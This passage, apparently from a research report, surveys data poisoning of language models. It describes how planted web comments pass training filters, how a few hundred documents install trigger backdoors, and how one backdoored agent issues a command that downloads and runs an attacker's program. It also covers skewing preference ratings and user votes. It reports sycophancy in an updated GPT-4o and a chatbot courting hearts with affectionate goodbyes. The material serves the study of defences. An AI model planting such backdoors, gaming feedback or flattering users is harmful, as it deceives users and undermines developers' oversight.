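The three filters together pass 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole process passes about 0.13%. In earlier experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Getting that many into the corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013).

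Most of those attempts would be on pages with no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 successful comments. But not every page with comments accepts them from anybody. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only about 23% had forms open to people without an account. If the same proportion held for the original sample and the attacker used only open forms, the number of attempts would rise from 190,000 to more than 800,000. Graf and colleagues consider between 100,000 and a million pages feasible with automated posting.

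They also point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of documents. But 0.13% is the most an attacker could achieve by commenting on every page that has comments. In Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl of 2.10 billion pages, that would mean about 71 million comments. Wikipedia's share of documents can also understate its importance, because some developers repeat its articles in their training data. It made up 1.5% of the Pile, an older open corpus.

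Graf and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write comments containing false or defamatory claims, then revise its approach over several rounds using feedback on which comments had survived. Later comments did not survive significantly more often.

### Advertisements and rewriting

Advertisers can put text on other people's sites, usually without the site's owner approving each advertisement, but this text seems rarely to reach Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising spaces in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% were empty placeholders, because the automated auctions that fill these spaces run only when a browser executes the page's JavaScript.

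They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most of the ad spaces filled, but 75.9% of the advertising units were in frames, which are separate documents displayed inside the page, and the extraction process didn't capture their contents. A few units contained ordinary text, but it was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. The study excluded sponsored articles and other material that publishers place on their own pages, which a crawler could read like any other text.

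Rewriting is a more selective obstacle to planted text. Some developers have a language model rephrase crawled pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of planted text into pages that had already passed the filters, using 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

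| Planted text | What had to survive | Pages where it did |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| An unsafe answer following a trigger | The unsafe content | 70.0% |
| The same unsafe answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Random characters following a trigger | The trigger and the characters | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated word for word | The repetition | 1.0% |

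The paraphrasing model usually keeps the meaning of a sentence but replaces unusual strings of characters. Praise for a kettle has about a two-in-three chance of surviving. The figure of 250 documents comes from experiments with backdoors, which generally depend on an exact trigger, so rewriting would make that attack much harder. If a developer rewrote every page and 6.7% of the triggers survived, an attacker would need about 2.8 million attempts instead of 190,000. Rewriting offers far less protection against false claims, at least with this model and this instruction.

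### How far the estimate carries over

Graf and colleagues tested real posting only on websites they ran themselves, because posting on live websites could have harmed the sites and their users. The 0.13% therefore does not account for moderators who delete a comment, spam protection that blocks it, or a crawler that never returns to the page.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence from text that was actually online. They took archived pages from a maze generated by Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in endless generated pages, and ran them through FineWeb's filters. 3.0% survived. They then searched part of the published FineWeb corpus, covering two crawls that had captured 36 of the maze's pages, and found one of them. At a 3.0% survival rate, about one would be expected. A single page is weak evidence, but the match shows that simulated filtering can give a realistic estimate when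 the pipeline is public.

Commercial developers' private filters could give a very different result. Dolma 3's English check removed about 60% of the pages that reached it, and a developer building a multilingual model might keep many of those. If a company's filters passed 0.5% of pages with comments instead of 5.5%, an attacker would need about 2 million attempts to get 250 documents into its corpus. If they passed half, as C4's did with Poison Fountain's text, about 20,000 attempts would be enough.

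## What a small amount of planted text does to a model

Planting 250 documents in a training corpus was enough to create the simplest kind of backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Other effects took more text, worked less often or faded during post-training.

### Gibberish on cue

Researchers used to describe these attacks by their poison rate, the share of the training text that is planted. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and planted 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens. At the same rate, an attacker would have to plant 10 billion tokens in a corpus of 10 trillion. If the rate decides whether an attack works, large models are fairly safe simply because they are trained on so much text.

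In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would work instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model was therefore trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

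Each planted document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then a long run of random tokens. A model that has learned the connection produces gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested for this by having the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p per token, where p is the token's probability, so if every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Gibberish has a high perplexity because its tokens are hard to predict. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

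With 100 planted documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Charts that Anthropic published with the study show that the smallest model learned the backdoor later and more weakly than the others, with perplexity rising by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

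The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack therefore worked just as well when the poisoned share of the training text was about 20 times smaller.

Gibberish is convenient for researchers because they can measure it right after pretraining. It is less useful to most people who want to steer a model, because it can spoil an answer but can't control what the answer says. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that requires coherent text. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining, and added texts that switched from English to German after a trigger. These made up between 0.1% and 5% of the samples. At every rate, the model's tendency to switch languages depended mainly on how many poisoned samples it had been trained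 on so far.

Crowding the poisoned samples into fewer batches made each one somewhat less effective. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch of texts, and the researchers suspect it needs a certain number of adjustments to learn the behaviour, however many poisoned samples each batch contains.

### False medical claims and favoured brands

Companies and propagandists usually want to affect the answer everybody gets. A kettle maker, for example, has little use for a trigger phrase, because customers would never type it.

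Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* by replacing a small part of the Pile, the older open corpus, with AI-written medical misinformation. For vaccines, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) took 2,000 articles and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content, according to the result quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The team generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours.

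Alber and colleagues also found that the corrupted models matched clean ones on the benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, that researchers routinely use for medical models. A developer who relied on those scores would have had no reason to suspect the model. A general medical test may contain few questions about any particular planted claim.

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments survive filtering, also measured how such text affects a model trained on it. For each of three pairs of competitors, such as Citroën and Renault, they wrote 60 short questions and answers that favoured one side. They planted 40 of these and kept 20 for testing. They then compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the promoted brand with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A model with no preference would give the promoted brand the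 higher probability about half the time.

The experiment covered five model sizes and three poison rates, with about 40 tokens of training text per parameter. Fine-tuning then trained the models further on a smaller set of examples, in this case clean conversations about safety and general topics. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the poisoned models preferred the planted brand than clean models of the same size did.

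| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted | 0.1% planted, after fine-tuning | Share of effect kept at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

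Before fine-tuning, a poison rate of 0.1% shifted models of every size about 20 points towards the planted brand. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 40% of that shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. The largest model then favoured the planted brand by 2.3 points at the lowest poison rate, 3.3 at the middle rate and 2.6 at the highest, so a hundredfold increase in planted text made essentially no difference. Differences this small could also be noise, because each brand pair had only 20 test questions.

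Most of these figures come from text formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily catch. Graf and colleagues also planted the same questions and answers without any labels, which is closer to what people write in comment sections. Before fine-tuning, the effect was nearly as large. After fine-tuning, it was 0.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 in the largest, so no measurable effect remained.

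The experiment also favored the attacker by repeating the planted texts many times. A poison rate of 0.1% in the largest model's 52 billion tokens comes to 52 million planted tokens, all made from 40 short texts, so the model must have trained on each text more than ten thousand times.

### A planted command

Some models work as agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, so a backdoor in one can do direct damage. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes the agent respond to a trigger by issuing a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

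They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text with a poison rate of 0.1%. They then trained the models to act as agents, using clean data in three stages: about 144,000 example conversations and tasks, then about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers, then 200 command-line tasks that a computer could check.

One of their triggers was a file path containing a certain company's name. A user at that company might include such a path in a request without any help from the attacker. The researchers tested the agents on 995 requests with paths that had not appeared in the planted documents. They gave each agent 32 tries at every request and counted the attack as successful if at least one try produced the malicious command.

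| Parameters | Requests with at least one success in 32 tries | Success rate of a single try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Counting a request as a success if any of its 32 tries works makes sense for an attacker, because a working agent may meet the trigger many times and one malicious command can be enough. A user making a single request faces the risk in the last column. Some requests set off the backdoor often, while others hardly ever did. If every try by the 1.7-billion model had independently had a 10.9% chance of success, about 97% of requests would have produced at least one success, but only 51.9% did.

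The clean post-training didn't remove the behaviour. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after the example conversations, 91.3% after the paired answers and 92.7% after the checkable tasks. It averaged 30.2% before any post-training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands, and so could not reliably act on the planted rule.

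Ordinary testing would have missed the poisoning. The poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on general benchmarks after pretraining. On requests without the trigger, the finished agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of tries, and clean models never issued it.

A second trigger, a string of characters that hardly ever occurs in normal text, worked much less well. The attacker has to place the string where the agent will read it, which the researchers simulated by adding it to unrelated tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model then issued the command in 1.8% of individual tries, and at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of tasks.

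The format of the planted documents made an even bigger difference. Hu and colleagues compared documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose with mock conversations in which an assistant followed it. With the company-name trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 92.7% after training on the prose and 3.2% after training on the mock conversations.

Planted prose worked better than mock conversations, even though the conversations look more like the agent's eventual work. Hu and colleagues suggest that examples teach the model a way of responding, which thousands of clean conversations in post-training can then replace, while a prose statement teaches something more like a fact. Post-training shows the model how to use a command line but contains nothing that contradicts that fact, so the model can still apply it in a format the attacker never saw. This explanation fits the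 way the behaviour emerged after the first stage of post-training, but the experiment doesn't establish it directly. Planted prose is also harder to filter out than imitation chat transcripts, because it is harder to tell from legitimate web text.

### What post-training removes

Post-training removed one of the four behaviours that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted in models. Three of the four depended on a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a preference for certain products or false facts, needed no trigger. Post-training used example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. It removed compliance with harmful requests, the behaviour that its safety part worked against most directly. The other three behaviours still had a measurable effect, and gibberish survived even at a poison rate of 0.001%.

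Souly and colleagues got a similar result by training directly against the language-switching backdoor. They showed the poisoned Pythia model German questions without the trigger, paired with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, 100 such examples lowered the rate to below 30%.

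These results suggest that post-training is best at removing behaviours that it happens to target. A developer who knew that an agent might run a particular malicious command could train against it, but a developer who did not know would need luck to remove the behaviour.

A large amount of clean training can also weaken a backdoor. In one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a model learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but the backdoor had almost disappeared after further training on 100,000 exclusively harmless instructions. Clean pretraining also weakened the language-switching backdoor, but slowly. Five poisoned batches near the end of a 143,000-batch run still had some effect when the run finished.

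### Number or share

An attacker would have to plant far more text if the effect depends mainly on the planted documents' share of the training data rather than their number. At a poison rate of 0.001%, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, the equivalent of 13,000 comments as long as the one about the Varnley kettle. If the number matters more, 13,000 such comments in GPT-6 Astra's corpus might have a comparable effect before post-training, but if the share matters more, it would take at least 2.5 million.

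Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training text. In runs with half and double the usual amount of text, the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models learned the backdoor after roughly the same number of planted documents in every case. Comparisons across model sizes are harder to interpret because larger models read more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but also generally learn more from each example, and these effects might cancel out. The half and double runs help to address this because they varied only the amount of clean text and kept model size the same.

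Fine-tuning follows the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo the language switch using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to get a success rate above 80%. They fitted a formula to the results, where n is the number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and the success rate approaches 1 as the exponent approaches zero. By this formula, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model in 161 runs and found that whether an agent learned a hidden action depended on the number of poisoned examples. The agent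 never learned it from fewer than 750, even when they made up 49% of the data.

Graf and colleagues' figures suggest that the effect of planted opinions also depends on the amount of planted text rather than its share of the training data, at least before fine-tuning. The share might have mattered more here, because clean text contains plenty of other opinions about the same brands. Their larger models were trained on more text, so a low poison rate in a large model can mean the same amount of planted text as a high rate in a small one. The table pairs such cases, and in every row the larger model's poison rate was a tenth of the smaller one's.

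| Planted tokens, in millions | Shift in the smaller model | Shift in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 and 0.28 | 65 million parameters: +9.5 | 709 million: +11.1 |
| 0.60 and 0.52 | 150 million: +16.0 | 1.3 billion: +11.2 |
| 2.6 and 2.8 | 65 million: +18.6 | 709 million: +17.6 |
| 6.0 and 5.2 | 150 million: +20.1 | 1.3 billion: +18.7 |

Cutting the share of planted text by a factor of ten made little difference to the shift in three of the four rows and reduced it by less than a third in the other. If the share determined the shift, the larger model in the first row should have shifted by about 3.0 points, as the 65-million-parameter model did at the same rate of 0.001%. However, Graf and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean text on its own, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of dilution from the larger models' greater ability to learn.

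A plausible reason why clean text dilutes backdoors so little is that training on a page changes the model's predictions mostly for text that resembles the page. If a trigger never occurs in the clean text, training on another billion clean tokens would hardly change what the model has learned about the trigger.

Hu and colleagues' experiments at lower poison rates look at first like evidence against a constant number of documents. With the rare-character trigger, they planted 2,500 documents containing about 500,000 tokens in the 4-billion-parameter model's corpus. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained slightly less text, 420,000 tokens, and made up about a third as large a share of the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus. Yet Hu and colleagues' finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of tasks, and in 0.07% of single tries.

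Hu and colleagues had both a higher number and a higher share, so neither explains the gap. The two studies also tested different behaviours. Hu and colleagues' agent had to reproduce an exact command in the middle of an unrelated task, after three stages of post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues' models only had to start writing nonsense, and the researchers tested them straight after pretraining. The number an attacker needs may well stay constant as the corpus grows, but be far higher for some behaviours than for others.

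Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents and had no success at any of the three sizes. But their documents averaged about 200 tokens, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues', so they planted only about an eighth as much text. It is unclear whether the "near-constant number" should be counted in documents or tokens. If the total amount of text matters, matching Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would take about 10,500 comments as short as the kettle one. With about 1 in 25 planted comments surviving, an attacker would have to post about 265,000, compared with 6,300 if only the number of documents matters.

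Hu and colleagues held the number of planted documents constant while the corpus grew, but the results are too erratic to support a conclusion. With 50,000 documents and the rare-character trigger, the agents issued the command at least once on 0.6% of tasks at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. Each figure comes from a single training run. At the 0.1% rate, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with this trigger gave results from 3.8% to 20.0%.

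### Whether size protects or exposes

Souly and colleagues found larger models about as easy to poison as small ones. Hu and colleagues found them much easier to poison, and Graf and colleagues found them harder to poison after fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues trained models of all three sizes on the same amount of text at the same poison rate, so dilution can't explain why the success rate with the company-name trigger rose with model size from 13.1% to 92.7%. Results varied considerably between runs, but even the least successful run at 4 billion parameters (87.9%) beat the most successful at 1.7 billion (83.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

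Their design also varied the ratio of training tokens to parameters. With 100 billion tokens each, the smallest model had about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. A small model trained on so much clean text may have had less capacity left to learn a rare rule. Hu and colleagues kept the ratio at about 25 for every size in the runs with 50,000 documents. Success did not rise steadily with size in those runs, but they were the erratic single runs, and the poison rate also fell as the models grew.

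Graf and colleagues' opposite result concerns an opinion that applies to everybody, and the difference between opinions and triggers probably explains part of the disagreement. A planted preference affects the model whenever it compares the two brands, and clean post-training contains many balanced answers to similar questions. Learning to give balanced answers could weaken the preference even if the training data never mention Citroën, and a larger model may learn this more thoroughly. A trigger doesn't appear in clean post-training, so the behaviour attached to it gets much less correction.

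Larger models don't always lose planted opinions, though. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that planted preferences and factual errors survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, more than five times the size of Graf and colleagues' largest. They used the same 0.1% poison rate but different post-training data, so the fading that Graf and colleagues observed may owe as much to their choice of conversations as to the size of their models.

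Graf and colleagues also did not test an unknown brand. Citroën, Boeing and Pfizer appear in a lot of ordinary text, from which a model can form other associations. Varnley would appear in almost none, so planted praise might make up most of what a model learned about it. But because the brand is so obscure, the model could also rarely mention it unless a user named it first.

Poisoning also reduces a model's general quality on clean text as the poison rate rises, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) suggests that this harm, too, grows with model size.

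### Beyond 13 billion parameters

The largest model in these pretraining experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra's training text is at least 38 times as long. If the number of documents an attacker needs also stays constant up to that size, 250 documents would be a tiny share of the training text, but none of the published runs covered here comes close to testing this. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

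Hu and colleagues expect the most capable models to be at least as vulnerable as their own. They base this on models of three sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters. They also point out that many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model reads mostly high-quality text, and nobody knows how well a backdoor would survive it. Post-training at a large company is likely to involve far more than 144,000 examples and 200 checkable tasks. It could weaken more planted behaviours, or make the model better at acting on them, as the first stage did for the agents.

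The successful backdoors were also simple. The gibberish and the malicious command both followed a fixed pattern. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether planted text could teach an agent to adapt its commands to the computer it is running on, or to put a different subtle flaw in each program it writes.

All these researchers put the planted text straight into a corpus. None of them tracked planted text from a live web page through a company's private filters and full post-training into a model that the public uses.

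## Steering a model through ratings and feedback

Developers use ratings during post-training, so someone who manipulates them avoids the crawling, filtering and rewriting that stop most planted web text. But raters have less control than people who plant text, because they usually judge answers that the model wrote.

### From a rating to the parameters

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides it into four stages. First, the developer trains the pretrained model on example conversations. The model then writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and a person marks the better answer in each pair. Next, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training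 adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A common formula turns the reward model's scores, r, into predicted choices:

P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A lead of 2 points raises it to 88% for the higher-scoring answer. If raters keep preferring answers that name the Varnley kettle, training the reward model on their choices widens the lead of such answers. The last stage then makes the language model more likely to name the Varnley, even in reply to prompts for which no one has rated answers. This stage can also magnify the reward model's mistakes. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that it can favour the very answers that the reward model overvalues, so the errors don't average out.

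Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers, and a similar method called KTO uses up or down votes on single answers. Raters cannot steer training on tasks that a computer can check because, as *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, no outside preference labels enter the process.

### Why exaggeration pays

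Suppose five people rate, from 0 to 10, how warmly an assistant should recommend the Varnley, and the developer aims for the mean. Their honest ratings are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so the mean is 6. If the rater who wants an 8 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 6.4, which is closer to 8. The median, or middle rating, stays at 6. That rater could move the median only by reporting less than 6, which would lower it.

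The other raters have the same incentive. If they all respond to each other, the two lowest end up reporting 0 and the two highest 10, and the middle rater must also report 10 to keep the mean at 6. Honest ratings happen to give the same result, but the developer now sees two people strongly opposed and three strongly in favour, when all five held moderate views.

The median does not protect against extra accounts. If the last rater opens two more accounts and reports 10 from each, the median rises to 7.

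Most developers collect comparisons or votes, in which nobody can report a 10, but raters can still exaggerate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a result that RLHF can in effect use the Borda count when it combines feedback from people with different aims. Under this voting rule, each rater gives an answer one point for every rival they rank below it. Suppose five raters compare an answer that recommends the Varnley, one that recommends a competitor, and one that is useless. Three raters rank the competitor first and the Varnley second, two reverse that order, and all five put the useless answer last. The competitor wins by 8 points to 7. If the two Varnley supporters falsely rank the useless answer above the competitor, the competitor drops to 6 points and the Varnley wins with 7.

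### What honesty costs

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer must give up to get this property. In their model, k raters each compare n pairs of answers. An answer's value to a rater is a weighted sum of its features, and the developer wants the highest average value across raters.

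The paper gives a small example in which a rater gains by lying. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about brevity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on brevity. If both rate honestly, A wins with a total value of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike brevity, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first rater's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the two raters' combined value falls from 1 to 0.75.

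A single strategic rater can do far more damage in the worst case. The rater can make an existing method choose a model worth almost nothing to the group by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

Preventing this completely can also make the outcome much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible value, or 1% with 100 raters. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must follow one voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among such rules. Suppose each rater has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all of them share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each. The shared choice has a total value of nearly k, but following any one rater yields only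 about 1.

The researchers avoid this result by restricting the problem. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each rater's weights separately from that rater's comparisons, then takes the median weight for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights that fit the data. The method assumes that the developer can adjust every feature of the model's behaviour independently. In the example, lying about brevity worked because choosing between A and B changed both features at once. Real answers often involve such trade-offs, since adding detail usually makes an answer longer.

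Under this assumption, honesty is nearly the best policy. With d features, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons per rater halve the limit. The bound on how far the chosen model falls short of the best one grows with

√(d/k) + k·√(d/n)

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing. That might work for a small group of hired raters, but it doesn't work for millions of users who each vote a few times. The developer also has to know which ratings came from the same person. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, which protects privacy but would complicate such a method.

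Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that a simpler approach is strategyproof. For each choice between two options that the model will face, the developer counts how many people prefer each option and ignores how strongly they prefer it, so exaggeration has no effect. But a majority with a slight preference can outvote a minority that cares a great deal. Picking one person at random and following that person's preferences is also strategyproof. Both results assume the developer already has a full statement of each person's preferences, so they don't address the problem of estimating those preferences from a few noisy comparisons.

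Paying raters for honesty is another option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can encourage truthful answers even when nobody can check them immediately. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical. They may also be too small, since a kettle maker, for example, may gain more from a recommendation than any rater earns. Advertisers can also pay to shift a model's answers.

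Developers can't simply discard ratings that look unreliable, either. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from preference data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts. A rater who always favours the Varnley would also pass that filter, because their ratings would be perfectly consistent.

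### Poisoned preference data

Rando and Tramèr studied an attack in which a hired rater plants a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In a public set of about 42,500 comparisons, they added a trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the labels on the two answers to each of those prompts. They then trained reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured how often each gave the safer answer a higher score.

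Poisoning 212 of the comparisons (0.5%) reduced the reward models' accuracy from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Poisoning 4% reduced it to about 30%. Without the trigger, the reward models performed normally even with 10% of the data poisoned.

Corrupting the finished language model took about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. In the last stage of training, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer choose what to label. The experiment assumed that the developer would reuse the attacker's prompts in this stage. Less poisoned data was enough when the models trained for longer or the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic.

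More recent work on DPO found a similar gap between what a model learns to prefer and what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment that poisoned 10% of the preference pairs used to train two small models. The models gave the planted answer a higher probability than its alternative on 6.5% and 1.3% of prompts before training, and on 98.7% and 99.6% afterwards. Yet the attack succeeded on only 30% of test prompts with one model and 7% with the other. The paper suggests that this is because DPO trains a model to rank one answer above another. The higher-ranked answer can still be much less probable than a third answer that was not in the pair.

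This indirectness makes attacks harder to aim. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that preference labels affect the trained model less predictably than numerical rewards do. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of reversed labels.

### One user's votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what an ordinary user, who lacks a hired rater's access to data, could do with only a chat window and the voting buttons. The user can't write the model's answers, but can word a request so that the model sometimes gives a true answer and sometimes a false one, then vote for the false one. If the developer trains the model on those votes, the training changes the parameters behind everyone's answers.

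The researchers simulated this with Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 of which came from the attacker. One goal was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. On questions with one true and one false option, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% of the time after, or 65% if the attacker's requests had included the question itself. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

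The attack was much less effective on open questions. When the researchers asked about the animal or the false financial news without offering options, the model returned to its earlier answers, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were planted. With 5,000 of 10,000 planted, it gave false answers 16% of the time. But when they put false answers to plain questions directly into the training data, 200 examples were enough to make 93% of open answers false. Preference training can therefore teach a model a new claim, but votes on oddly worded requests are a poor way to do it.

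Computer code was an exception. After 200 planted examples, the model wrote a known security flaw into 60% of its solutions to open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than teaching it a new concept that contradicts what it knows. If so, votes could more easily shift a model's preference between two kettle brands it knows than teach it about a new one.

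The researchers also found that the number of planted votes mattered more than their share, as in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. With 100 planted examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before any poisoning. The result also depended on the training method. With DPO, the reported effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The researchers did not train a commercial model, and their tests were far smaller than a commercial training run. The first step of the attack, getting a model to produce the requested false statements, worked on GPT-5 about 43% of the time.

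### Products that learn from feedback

Ordinary users have already changed a major model's behaviour without trying to. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A small user trial before release had looked positive.

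*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict which of its Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart from the user. About 0.1% of messages received one, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of one million examples. In a live test, a chatbot model trained with a small weight on this reward model received 9.7% more hearts than one trained without it, and a model with three times that weight received 28% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety. With too much weight on hearts, the model began to add affectionate goodbyes that attracted them.

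Han and colleagues knew that some of the feedback was adversarial but did little to filter it, relying on a separate safety score to limit the harm. That score would probably not catch a campaign to promote a product, such as a kettle.

The coding company Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. An attacker could therefore see results the same day and adjust, though each update draws on billions of tokens from other interactions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a similar system that learns from whether users accept Cursor's code suggestions, and they call such frequent updates unusual.

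Other companies disclose less. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on individual users' interactions with its Copilot coding assistant unless they opted out. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the data. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that staff review feedback and that Google uses it to develop its models, even if the user has turned off activity saving. Google's *What happens when you send feedback* says the company won't directly train its main models on users' content from Gemini Notebook, its research tool, unless they give feedback.

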